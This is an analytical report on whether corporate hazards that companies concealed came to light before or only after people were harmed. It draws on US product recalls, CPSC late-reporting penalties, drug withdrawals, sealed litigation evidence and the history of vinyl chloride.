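# Whether concealed hazards surfaced before visible harm or only after victims appeared

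## What it means for a hidden hazard to surface before harm

Companies are often the first to learn that one of their products or plants is dangerous, because they run the animal tests, log the complaints and employ the engineers who work out how a part might fail. Regulators and customers largely depend on companies to act on what they find or disclose it, and sometimes companies do neither. A *concealed hazard* is a danger that people inside an organisation had evidence of but did not disclose to those at risk or to the authorities. Some concealed hazards come to light before anyone is harmed, and others only after deaths, clusters of illness or crashes have prompted lawyers, reporters and investigators to look.

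The definition does not depend on motive. Managers who doubted a worrying test result and filed it away concealed a hazard, as did managers who understood the result and lied about it. A company with no evidence of danger concealed nothing, however dangerous its product turned out to be. A company that reported the danger to a regulator in confidence did not conceal it in this sense either, even if its customers never learned of it.

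### Four dates

Judging whether a hazard surfaced in time means putting dates to events. There is a precedent in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of case studies on environmental, workplace and consumer hazards. The agency asked the expert behind each study to identify when the early warnings came and to trace how people used or ignored them. A concealed hazard needs four dates, because information can exist for years before outsiders see it:

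- The *first internal warning* is the earliest dated test, memo, complaint or estimate inside the organisation that pointed to the danger.
- The *first identified victim* is the first person whose injury or death was publicly linked to the hazard. The date that counts is that of the injury, even if the link took years to establish.
- The *hazard becomes public* when outsiders learn that the danger exists, whether or not they learn what the organisation knew.
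- The *internal evidence becomes public* when outsiders see proof of what the organisation knew and when.

Dating the first internal warning requires deciding whose knowledge counts, since a junior chemist may spot a danger years before any director hears of it. In guidance to chemical firms, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2003) treats a firm as having information as soon as any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has it. That rule is workable for dating warnings, though it can make an organisation look better informed than its leaders were. The first identified victim gives only the latest possible date for the start of harm, because earlier victims may have died of the same cause without anyone noticing.

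An invented example shows how the dates can differ. In 2001 an engineer at a company that makes electric bicycle batteries writes a memo reporting that the cells can burst into flame if charged after a hard knock. The company keeps selling them. In 2004 a university laboratory unaware of the memo tests some of the batteries, gets the same result and publishes it. The company replies that the tests were unrealistic. In 2006 one of the batteries starts a fire in a flat, killing a cyclist. The cyclist's family sues, and in 2009 its lawyers read the memo aloud in court.

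The hazard became public two years before the death, but the internal evidence became public three years after it. The danger therefore surfaced before harm by one measure and after harm by the other. This matters because the laboratory's finding was enough for a cyclist deciding whether to charge the battery in the hallway, while a regulator deciding whether to believe the company's reply needed the memo.

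Proof that a company knew of a danger also reveals the danger, so it can come out at the same time as the hazard or later, but never before. If someone had leaked the memo in 2003, the public would have learned about the danger and the company's knowledge of it well before the fire. If the laboratory had never bought the batteries, outsiders would have first learned of the danger from the fire, and the memo would have come out later or not at all.

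### The possible outcomes

A hazard *surfaced before harm* if it became public before the first identified victim was injured. It *surfaced after victims* if it became public only after someone had suffered an injury that outsiders traced to it. Most of the debate about hidden hazards concerns these two outcomes, but there are two others.

*Coping with Insidious Injuries* (1988), by the sociologists Calhoun and Hiller, lists four things that can obscure the cause of an injury. The injury may appear only after a delay, affect only some of the people exposed, take the form of a disease that also has other causes, or occur in people scattered across the population. Some hazards have all four features. A statistician may be able to estimate how many extra people such a hazard made ill, but no one can tell which people they were. The harm was *never visible*, so there is no first identified victim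 against which to date the hazard's discovery.

The remaining outcome is *repaired without disclosure*. A company finds the fault, redesigns the part and tells no one. If the repair comes early enough, nobody is harmed, although customers who still own the old version may unknowingly remain at risk. Quiet repairs and diffuse harms both leave few traces outside company archives, so any collection of known cases will contain too few of them. The share of *exposed* hazards that came out before harm is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share for all hazards.

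### Why an injury exposes what a danger does not

In the example, thousands of people owned a battery that might burn, but hardly any of them had a reason to call a lawyer before the 2006 fire. The fire left one family with a loss, and they wanted an explanation.

In many courts, people can seek compensation only after a loss. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had placed misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible terrorists. The Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages. It rejected the other 6,332 people's damages claims over alerts that had stayed in the agency's files, because the risk that an alert might get out did not count as a harm. It gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. Arriving safely is ordinarily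 "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit," but she can sue if he hits her car.

Even after the ruling, people who face a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a federal court for an order to prevent the harm, and state courts follow their own rules on who may sue. But the U.S. Supreme Court also remarked that it was hard to see how a risk could support a claim by people who did not know about it. People exposed to a concealed hazard are in that position, and they cannot ask a judge to stop a danger they do not know about.

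The injured person must then connect the injury to the product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, part of an influential summary of American injury law, identifies a special problem with toxic substances, which is proving the connection between the substance and a specific disease. A burnt-out flat with a battery at the centre of the fire does not present this problem.

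The next stage of the lawsuit is *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The US federal rule, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, lets each party obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it could not be used as evidence at trial. Privileged material, which usually includes confidential exchanges with a lawyer, is exempt. The family's lawyers can therefore demand test reports, emails and complaint logs that no customer or journalist could have demanded. Because the material must be relevant to a claim, nobody can obtain it this way where nobody can sue. The documents may also stay out of public view, since a judge can issue a *protective order* that keeps them confidential.

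European law is moving in the same direction, and it also starts from damage that has already occurred. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant who makes a plausible case can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive compensates only death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the loss of non-professional data, so exposure to a danger alone does not qualify.

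Injuries also bring hazards to officials' attention. The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires US employers to report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, within eight hours. They have 24 hours to report a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Neither deadline applies when a machine nearly kills someone but causes none of these injuries.

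*Reporting on Risk* (Singer and Endreny, 1994) analysed 1,275 stories about hazards that American newspapers, magazines and television carried in 1960 and 1984. In both years, stories about hazards that had caused deaths or injuries were longer and more prominent than the rest. Journalists reported the numbers of dead and of houses destroyed, but seldom the probability of harm. That evidence is old, but *The media and public risk* (Kitzinger, 2008) described a similar pattern, in which a leak or spill makes the news but steady background pollution does not, and a lack of victims can make a risk less newsworthy. It also noted that conflict and cover-ups can drive coverage when there has been no disaster. If so, a hidden memo may interest an editor more than a danger the company had always admitted.

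Calhoun and Hiller argued that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information about dangerous products. Lawsuits may therefore help to keep hazards hidden until litigation reveals them.

### Signature diseases and near misses

How quickly an injury leads back to its cause depends a good deal on how unusual the injury is. A *signature disease* is an illness so rare that a few cases in one place point to one cause. Suppose 100,000 people are exposed to a hypothetical chemical, and 6,000 of them would have developed lung cancer anyway. If the chemical adds 60 cases, nobody will notice, because chance alone moves the total by about 75 cases either way. If it instead causes 60 cases of a cancer that normally strikes one person in a million, three cases at one factory would be enough to alarm the factory doctor, since the expected number in the whole group without the chemical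 is 0.1.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges, defines a signature disease more strictly, as one that does not occur at all without exposure to a particular agent. *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual*, a post on the legal blog Schachtman Law, accepts one of the manual's examples, asbestosis, but warns that doctors often cannot tell it from other scarring of the lungs. It rejects the other, a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy, because that cancer also occurs, rarely, without the drug. A disease only has to be rare to bring a hazard to light. But a signature disease cannot reveal the hazard before harm, because the cases that make up the cluster are the victims.

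A *near miss* is a failure that could have killed or injured people but did not. It gives an organisation physical proof of the danger and the best opportunity it will get to remove it. The University of Utah's *A near miss*, which takes its definition from OSHA and the National Safety Council, adds that warnings or near misses preceded most serious incidents. That may well be true, but because it starts from the accidents, it doesn't show how many near misses led to a repair and how many led to nothing.

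Whether a near miss makes a hazard public depends on who saw it. Political scientists call a sudden, rare event that pushes a problem up the public agenda a *focusing event*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of a potential focusing event that includes events revealing possible future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. A part that snaps in front of a crowd may meet that condition, unlike one that snaps in a company's own test hall.

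### Routes that need no victim

The most direct way for a hidden hazard to surface before harm is through a legal duty to report it. In the United States, companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a substantial hazard, even if no one has been harmed. A company that is truly unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Chemical companies have a similar duty under the Toxic Substances Control Act. They should report evidence of a "substantial risk" within 30 days, according to the EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*.

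The EPA lets the public look up the notices in an online database, but the CPSC may not disclose what a company has reported unless the company consents or the agency has filed a legal complaint, reached a settlement over the product, or published a health or safety finding. A manufacturer can therefore fully comply with the law while its customers remain unaware of the hazard. Both systems depend on the company to recognise the danger and report it, with penalties if it does not.

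Inspections depend less on the company's candour. A regulator's staff can enter a plant, examine the equipment and read the records without waiting for an accident. But much of what they read is what the company chose to write down.

A university, consumer group or rival can find a hazard without the company's involvement by buying the product and testing it, as the laboratory did with the batteries. This works much less well for a reactor or an unreleased prototype. Testing can show that a hazard exists, but not what managers knew about it. Outsiders can report what they find to a regulator. The EPA, for example, has accepted voluntary submissions about chemical risks since 1977, including reports from universities, unions and private citizens.

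Internal evidence usually surfaces only when someone inside acts. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to managers, a regulator or the public. Chemical companies that handle substantial-risk reports centrally must tell an employee who raised a concern whether they reported it to the EPA and, if they did not, that the employee has the right to report it directly. In the consumer goods industry, employers may not retaliate against a worker who gives information about violations to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. The CPSC's list does not include journalists, so an employee who leaks a memo to a newspaper can make the hazard and the internal evidence public at the same time, but without that protection.

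## What recalls, penalties, drug withdrawals and sealed lawsuits show

There is no register of concealed hazards, so any estimate of how often they surfaced before causing harm has to rely on counts made for other purposes. Consumer groups tally product recalls, regulators publish penalties, pharmacologists have traced drugs withdrawn from the market, and reporters have looked for sealed evidence in court files. Several of these counts include only cases in which someone had already been harmed, which limits what they can show about hazards that surfaced in time.

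### Product recalls

American product recalls come closest to a complete population, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes a notice for each one. The notice usually gives the number of incidents and injuries known by then. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tallies each year's notices. Its report *Safe at Home 2024* (Murray, 2024) covers the 321 new recalls announced in 2023. Of these, 76 (24 per cent) followed injuries, another eight followed deaths, and 25 followed fires that injured nobody. In 126 cases (39 per cent), the CPSC had received no report of any incident. The remaining 86 must have involved some lesser failure, such as a part that broke without hurting anyone. Counting these and the fires, about a third of the year's recalls came after something like a near miss.

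The 2024 figures are slightly worse. In *Safe at Home in 2025?*, Murray (2025) reviewed all 305 notices and linked 86 products (28 per cent) to injuries and 92 (30 per cent) to injuries, deaths or both. Murray excluded injuries repeated from an earlier recall. For example, the blender maker Vitamix reported 27 cuts, but Murray counted only 16 because the other 11 dated from its 2018 recall.

*An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026) counted a record 422 recalls, of which 208 cited breaches of federal rules. Those 208 involved only two minor injuries and no deaths, so at least 206 recalls had no reported injury. Injuries can therefore have figured in no more than about half of the year's recalls, though these totals don't give the exact share. PIRG counted 402 recalls and roughly 900 injuries for the year, according to Kiowa County Press' *Arizona consumer watchdogs warn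 of increasing product recalls*. That injury total doesn't show how many recalls involved injuries, since a single product can account for dozens.

In most recalls nobody concealed anything, so the recall figures don't show that about seven in ten concealed hazards surface before harm. A company typically learns of a fault from its own tests or from complaints, tells the CPSC and offers a refund or repair. About half of the recalls in 2023 went through Fast Track, a scheme in which a company reports a defect and tries to begin its recall within 20 working days. In return, the CPSC makes no finding that the product is a substantial hazard.

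Other recalls happen because a product, such as a cycle helmet or a baby lounger, fails a test required by a written standard, and the seller withdraws it whether or not anyone has been hurt. These recalls made up about 14 per cent of the total between 2016 and 2020 and nearly half in 2025, so a growing number of injury-free recalls may reflect tougher enforcement more than companies being more open. They cover only dangers that someone already understood well enough to write a test for.

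Products recalled with no reported incidents may still have harmed people. Thirteen of the 2023 recalls were for excessive lead, sometimes with other toxins, in products such as children's sippy cups and jewellery. Lead damages a child's brain without causing an incident that a parent could report, and the harm may not show for years.

Recalls can also come very late without any secrecy. In July 2019 the CPSC received a report of a severe brain injury to a rider of the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric skateboard that could stop suddenly and throw its rider forward. Four deaths followed between 2019 and 2021, and riders posted videos of the fault online. The CPSC issued a public warning in November 2022, and the manufacturer recalled all 300,000 boards in September 2023. Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026) describes a PIRG timeline, from 2011 to 2025,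 of what was known about straps on above-ground pools that give small children a foothold. Companies recalled the pools after nine children climbed in that way and drowned, according to KJRH's *The top 5 recalled products that might still be in your house*.

The case of the audio-visual carts that Luxor sold to schools looks more like concealment. Between 2006 and 2016 three children died when televisions fell on them from the carts. In May 2021 a person claiming to be a former Luxor employee wrote to the CPSC that the company knew of fatal accidents and had settled lawsuits over them without recalling the carts. Luxor recalled 84,700 carts in April 2023. If the letter was accurate, bereaved families had sued and settled before most schools that owned the carts heard of the danger.

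Companies keep some control over what the public learns even after a recall. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires the CPSC to notify a company, normally 15 days before publishing damaging information about a named product, and companies have used the section to block the release of records. Kids In Danger, a child safety charity, filed freedom-of-information requests for the progress reports on 96 children's products recalled in 2022. Its *Recall Reality* (2024) classes 34 of the reports as complete and 31 as incomplete. Another 23 were redacted under section 6(b), and the remaining eight were wrong, empty or still pending. Companies with redacted reports had the highest average number of incidents before the recall, and their recalls covered, on average, 4.7 times as many units as those with complete reports.

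Kids In Danger interprets this as companies with bad records shielding themselves, but company size may explain much of it. A firm that has sold 2.2 million baby rockers will collect more complaints than one that has sold 84 toy mirrors, and it is more likely to have lawyers who know section 6(b). Comparing incidents per unit sold would help separate the two explanations. The companies withheld information about how well their recalls were working, after the recall notices had already made the hazards public.

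### Penalties for late reporting

The cases most relevant to concealment are those in which the CPSC alleges that a company had evidence of a danger and did not report it promptly. The table below lists nine penalties announced between January 2023 and August 2026. The five from 2023 come from Murray's 2024 report. The later ones come from CPSC announcements, Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle* (2026) and Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). The CPSC's penalty database is the full record and may include others.

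| Company and product | Complaints and harm before the company reported | Recall | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton, treadmill | Over 150 complaints, 13 people injured, one child killed | May 2021 | $19.1 million, January 2023 |
| Generac, portable generator | Five finger amputations | July 2021 | $15.8 million, May 2023 |
| Whirlpool, electric cooktops | 157 complaints, two minor burns | August 2019 | $11.5 million, August 2023 |
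| BJ's Wholesale Club, air conditioner | House fire in 2016, after which a woman died | December 2021 | $9 million, September 2023 |
| HSN, clothes steamers | About 400 complaints of hot water spraying out, at least 91 injuries | May 2021 | $16 million, November 2023 |
| Royal Sovereign, supplier of the BJ's air conditioner | The same death | December 2021 | $16.0 million, by August 2025 |
| Clorox, Pine-Sol cleaner | Bacteria found in tanks and finished product; no injury alleged | October 2022 | $14.15 million, January 2026 |
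| Shimano, bicycle cranksets | Thousands of warranty claims, dozens of injuries | September 2023 | $11.5 million, March 2026 |
| Johnson Health Tech Trading, treadmill | 874 incident reports, at least 71 injuries | October 2022 | $16.9 million, August 2026 |

In eight of the nine cases, people had been injured or killed before the company reported. Two of the eight involve the same air conditioner, so counting by product gives seven out of eight. The furniture maker Bestar, the smartwatch maker Fitbit and the air-conditioning company Daikin also agreed to penalties in this period, but their cases are unclassified and not counted here. Including them would bring the total to between eight and eleven out of twelve.

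The most serious cases can end in criminal court. In November 2023 a jury convicted two former Gree USA executives of failing to report faulty dehumidifiers, which the CPSC potentially linked to four deaths and 450 fires. They were the first executives convicted of this offence. Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty in August 2025, was fined a further $8 million in April 2026, and has since closed.

Clorox is the exception in the table. In early 2019 its microbiologists wrote a report on contamination in storage tanks and finished cleaner, describing the bacterium as "possibly a Pseudomonad". That group includes a species that can cause serious infection in people with weakened immune systems. Shops and a distributor later complained of cloudy bottles. The CPSC says Clorox did not report the problem until September 2022, and the recall followed a month later. CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement,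 Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026) includes both the charges and the company's denial. Clorox says it notified the commission promptly after identifying the dangerous species.

According to the CPSC, the first internal warning came in early 2019, the hazard became public in October 2022, the internal evidence became public in January 2026, and no victim was identified at any point. But the lack of an identified victim is weaker evidence that nobody was harmed than it would be with a treadmill, because the bacterium is widespread in soil and water and a hospital treating an infected patient would have little reason to suspect the floor cleaner.

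The public learned of the hazard well before it learned what the company had known. For the eight penalties with a dated announcement, the CPSC published its account of the company's knowledge 20 months to just under four years after the recall. Owners couldn't have told from the recall notice whether the company had been collecting injury reports for years. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) alleges that the company had done so for a treadmill that changed speed without warning.

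Late reporting doesn't prove an intention to hide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$15.8 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violation Highlights Disagreements Within CPSC* reports that one CPSC commissioner approved the Generac settlement but thought the evidence could instead show that the delay came from "a failure to appreciate the nature of the hazard". Such a delay still counts as concealment in this report, whatever the motive.

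The way cases get onto the list is a more serious problem. American law requires the CPSC to weigh "the occurrence or absence of injury" when it sets a penalty. A company that withheld a worrying test result but whose product injured no one is therefore a less likely target than one with many burn complaints, and it leaves less evidence. So the eight out of nine probably overstates how often harm comes before a late report. The size of the penalties is no guide either. Clorox paid more than Shimano, and BJ's paid least although a woman had died. A statutory cap of $17.15 million for a related series of violations compresses the amounts. Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to abolish the cap.

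The number of penalties also rises and falls with the regulator's staffing and priorities, so a year with few penalties may be one in which few people were looking for violations. Murray counted five such settlements in 2023, three in 2022 and four in the six years before that. There were two in fiscal year 2025, during what Arnold & Porter, a law firm, called a period of "leadership changes and uncertainty". Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the commission had only one of its five seats filled, and that its 2026 budget request covered 459 staff, compared with about 545 in 2024.

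### Drug withdrawals

Dates are better documented for medicines, because doctors publish case reports and regulators record withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. They found 407 withdrawn products and excluded 312 for which no source gave death as a reason. For the remaining 95, they recorded when the drug was launched, when someone first reported a death, and when any country first withdrew it.

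Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death and 12 during the second year. The other 38, or 47 per cent, stayed on sale somewhere for more than two years after that death. The average delay was four years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses, which doctors and regulators may have been more ready to blame on misuse. The longest delay was for the sedative phenobarbital, which was first reported to have caused a death in 1929 and was first withdrawn in 1985, in Sweden.

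Over the decades, the first deaths were reported sooner after a drug's launch. The researchers suggest this is because more patients now take each new drug early on, which gives a rare reaction more chances to appear. But the time from the first reported death to withdrawal did not shorten consistently.

The same researchers widened the search to any harmful reaction, fatal or not, in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), which covered withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median delay from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the delay was between one and 15 years for the middle half of the drugs.

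Both reviews measure delay after harm. The 2015 review includes a drug only if someone has died, and the 2016 review only if someone has had a bad reaction, so neither can show how often a danger came to light before it hurt anyone. Licensing rules require companies to give regulators test results before a drug goes on sale, and a drug that fails at that stage never appears in a list of withdrawals.

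The delays don't measure secrecy either, because in most cases a doctor who kept up with the journals could have learned of the suspicion long before the drug was withdrawn. Physicians made 72 of the 95 first reports of a death, and only two came from clinical trials. The response took years, and the evidence was often weak. In 79 of the 95 cases it consisted of individual case reports, and randomised trials supported only eight withdrawals. A few reported deaths among thousands of ill patients leave real doubt about whether the drug was the cause.

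Some companies withheld information. Of eight deaths from the worming drug dithiazanine iodide, only two were reported in the medical literature, and the other six appeared in a company brochure. Onakpoya and colleagues also mention a manufacturer that was heavily fined for withholding safety data on a drug linked to numerous deaths. Their tables of dates can't distinguish such cases from those where everyone had the same information and argued about it.

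### Evidence under seal

Protective orders often limit the documents a company hands over in discovery to the opposing lawyers. A judge may grant such an order for good cause, such as protecting trade secrets. In a large case, the two sides commonly draft a single order covering all documents, and the judge signs it before anyone has handed any over. Each company then marks its own documents as confidential.

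The injured person's lawyers may challenge a document's confidential marking, but their job is to win compensation for their client, and they have little to gain from a long dispute over secrecy. If they attach a marked document to a court filing, they usually ask to file it under seal, which keeps the public from seeing it. A trial would normally bring the document into open court, but most cases settle first, and a settlement may require the lawyers to return or destroy what they received.

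In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest product cases in the federal courts, in which one judge handles many people's claims over the same drug, device or vehicle before trial. It found sealed material that bore on public health or safety in 55 of them, a little under half. The figure is probably a minimum, because outsiders can't read sealed exhibits and have to judge their contents from the public filings around them. The sample covers only the biggest cases, so it doesn't give a rate for ordinary lawsuits.

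Defence lawyers replied that the documents contain trade secrets competitors would exploit, and that allegations no court has tested can mislead the public. Both points have some force. Claimants' lawyers choose the most damaging lines from thousands of emails, and a patient who reads them in a newspaper may stop taking a drug that does more good than harm. But a judge can black out a formula and leave the number of injuries visible. A blanket order signed in advance makes it easy to avoid separating the two. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act (1990) forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard.

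Reuters' count of 115 cases concerns the time between the first victims and when other users can see what the company knew. Anyone who starts using the product during that time may be injured by a danger already described in a court file. The count can't show how many hazards surfaced before harm, because every case began with people who believed a product had injured them.

Public Justice, an American legal advocacy group that campaigns against court secrecy, has published a table of ten products for which evidence stayed hidden after people had been hurt. The group chose examples that support its case, so the table shows that this has happened repeatedly but not how often.

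### The "Late lessons" collection

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of ignored warnings. The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, and a 2013 volume adds 20 more. The editors mostly chose hazards whose harm was already well established, because they wanted to learn from the years in which governments and companies had failed to act. The collection can therefore help explain how warnings fail, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do. The 2013 volume does include five cases in which people heeded the early warnings.

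Many of the warnings in the collection were public from the start. The chapter on asbestos begins with a British factory inspector who described the dust's harmful effects in an official report of 1898. Officials and employers could read her findings but did very little for decades. Such cases resemble the drug withdrawals more than cases in which a company hid evidence. Secrecy was central in some other chapters, including the one on vinyl chloride, whose manufacturers withheld the results of animal tests.

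Another objection to the collection is that early warnings can be wrong, and a book about the correct ones understates the drawbacks of caution. A chapter in the second volume examined 88 supposed false alarms, judged only four to be genuine, and classed most of the others as real risks or unsettled scientific questions. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because the 88 included only alarms that someone had complained about.

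### Hazards that never reach a list

Hazards that never became public are missing from all of these sources, but the penalty cases include signs that companies quietly tried to fix products. Shimano allegedly made nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes to its cranksets between 2013 and 2022, and Johnson Health Tech Trading twice changed how it made its treadmill in 2021. The treadmill incidents continued after the changes, and the CPSC eventually charged the company. If the first change had worked, complaints would have declined, and the earlier reports might have stayed in the company's files.

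In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier calculated that diagonal winds could overload the steel frame of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower he had worked on that was completed the year before. The tower stands on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners, and the builders had bolted the frame's joints instead of welding them. LeMessurier told the owner and city officials, and welders quietly reinforced the joints at night. Because the city knew, the hazard was not strictly concealed, but tenants and neighbours learned how serious the engineers had thought it only when *The New Yorker* published the story in 1995. In 2019 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recalculated the wind loads with modern methods and found that diagonal winds did not pose the threat LeMessurier had feared, so it is uncertain whether the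 building needed the repair.

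## Vinyl chloride: animal results withheld until workers died

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC, causes angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare and usually fatal cancer of the blood vessels. Its history, one of the "Late lessons" cases, is easier to date than that of most concealed hazards, because a lawsuit forced manufacturers to hand over letters, minutes and memos going back to the 1950s. The first identified victim developed the cancer in 1961. The companies received their first internal warning, from animal experiments, in August 1972. The hazard became public in January 1974, when an American manufacturer announced that it was investigating the deaths of three workers. The internal evidence became public in 2001.

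### The gas and the people who breathed it

Vinyl chloride molecules join into chains inside large pressurised vessels to form PVC. Some of the gas never reacts, and it escapes when workers open a vessel to clean it. For decades, plants lowered men into the empty vessels to chip hardened plastic off the walls. *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride* (Falk and Steenland, 1998) puts the peak concentrations these men breathed at several thousand parts per million (ppm). The American limit for workplace air was 500 ppm from 1954. According to *Vinyl chloride*, a "Late lessons" chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, a consultant to one manufacturer noted in 1959 that this limit rested on a single guinea pig study from the 1930s.

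About 6,500 Americans worked in the plants that made vinyl chloride gas and the plastic PVC, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*. Many more people shaped finished PVC into pipes, records and flooring, usually while exposed to much lower concentrations of the gas. Until the mid-1970s manufacturers also used the gas as a propellant in hairspray. In 1969 the PVC maker B.F. Goodrich calculated that hairdressers in small rooms might breathe at least as much of it as workers in its own plants, according to company files excerpted in PBS's *The Program*.

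Toxicologists doubted the 500 ppm limit long before anyone suspected cancer. In May 1959 V. K. Rowe of Dow Chemical wrote to Goodrich that breathing that concentration all week would cause "rather appreciable injury". In 1961 Dow published animal results showing liver damage in rats at 500 ppm and in rabbits at 200 ppm, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. People who read toxicology journals could therefore have known about the liver damage. The body that set the limits proposed 50 ppm, but it postponed the change after 50 companies objected at a meeting in 1966.

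The companies were more secretive about a bone disease. In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined Goodrich's workers in Louisville, Kentucky, followed up a complaint about sore fingers and found four cases of acroosteolysis, a very rare condition in which the fingertip bones dissolve. All four men worked in the same part of the plant. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to find out "as quietly as possible" whether workers there had it too. In 1967 Goodrich researchers described 31 cases in a scientific article. Creech later testified that the first draft named vinyl chloride as the cause but the published version did not.

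Two years later the health committee of the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry's trade body, voted seven to three against accepting a university study of the disease as written. The study had recommended enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 ppm. The committee accepted it once the text said the cause was unknown.

### The animal experiments

The evidence of cancer came from research into the bone disease acroosteolysis. The Belgian company Solvay asked P. L. Viola, the doctor at its factory in Livorno, Italy, to study the disease in a long experiment. From 1967 Viola had rats breathe air containing 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride, 60 times the American limit, for four hours a day, five days a week, over a year. The rats developed tumours but not the bone disease, according to *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* by the BP scientist Duck (1975). After ten months 70 per cent of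 them had malignant tumours of the skin and lungs. Viola presented the results at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970 and published them the following year.

Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, had been finding abnormal cells in the saliva of Italian plastics workers, and he thought Viola's result needed a proper follow-up at lower doses. The result could be discounted because no worker breathed 30,000 ppm all day, and because Maltoni later described the tumours as cancers of the Zymbal gland, which is found in rats but not in humans.

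Maltoni's experiments began in July 1971. The Italian producer Montedison supported them first, and Solvay, the British company ICI and the French company Rhône-Progil joined later, but public institutions paid most of the cost. The project cost more than $2 million and used more than 7,000 rats, mice and hamsters over ten years. In the main inhalation tests, the animals breathed vinyl chloride at 50 to 10,000 ppm for four hours a day, five days a week, for up to a year. The researchers then observed them until they died naturally.

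Maltoni (1976), in *Occupational carcinogenesis. Predictive value of carcinogenesis bioassays*, wrote that his group realised in August 1972 that vinyl chloride was causing liver angiosarcomas and kidney tumours. He told the companies that supported the work and the American trade association, so they could protect their workers. By November the researchers had seen cancers in animals breathing 250 ppm, half the American limit.

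In the mouse results he published in 1976, 11 of 60 mice that breathed 250 ppm for 30 weeks developed angiosarcoma of the liver, compared with one of 60 at 50 ppm and none of 150 that breathed clean air. Lung tumours appeared in 33 of the mice at 250 ppm, two of those at 50 ppm and eight of the unexposed mice. Maltoni later reported tumours in rats at 10 ppm, though too few to be statistically significant, and none of the characteristic tumours at 1 ppm.

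### The secrecy agreement

In October 1972 American producers signed pledges to hold the European results "strictly in confidence" until the European sponsors agreed to release them. The European companies briefed them on 14 November at the trade association's headquarters in Washington. D. M. Elliott of ICI would not begin until everyone had cleared the tables of notepaper.

The confidentiality pledge stopped the companies from warning workers and officials, although sponsors often ask for confidentiality while research is unfinished, and the companies could have argued that Maltoni should be the one to publish. They did not think the results were doubtful. A February 1973 memo from the chemical company Ethyl recorded general agreement on "a positive carcinogenic effect above (or at?) 250 parts per million". According to a Union Carbide memo from the same month, Dow's reviewers thought the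 rat results "probably undeniable".

Union Carbide's memo also compared the company's liability to workers and to the public. Workers' compensation laws capped what a producer owed its employees, but a company selling the gas for aerosols had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". Several producers considered leaving the aerosol market. At a trade association meeting in January 1973, they worried that discouraging aerosol use too strongly might draw premature attention to factory conditions.

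That same month the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, formally requested all information on the dangers of vinyl chloride. A letter sent to Conoco in March raised a "moral obligation not to withhold" significant findings from the government. By 21 May the trade association planned not to "volunteer reference to the European project", though its representatives would not deny knowing about it if asked. Ten days later someone at Union Carbide wrote that the association's March letter to executives could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information did not at least reach the government.

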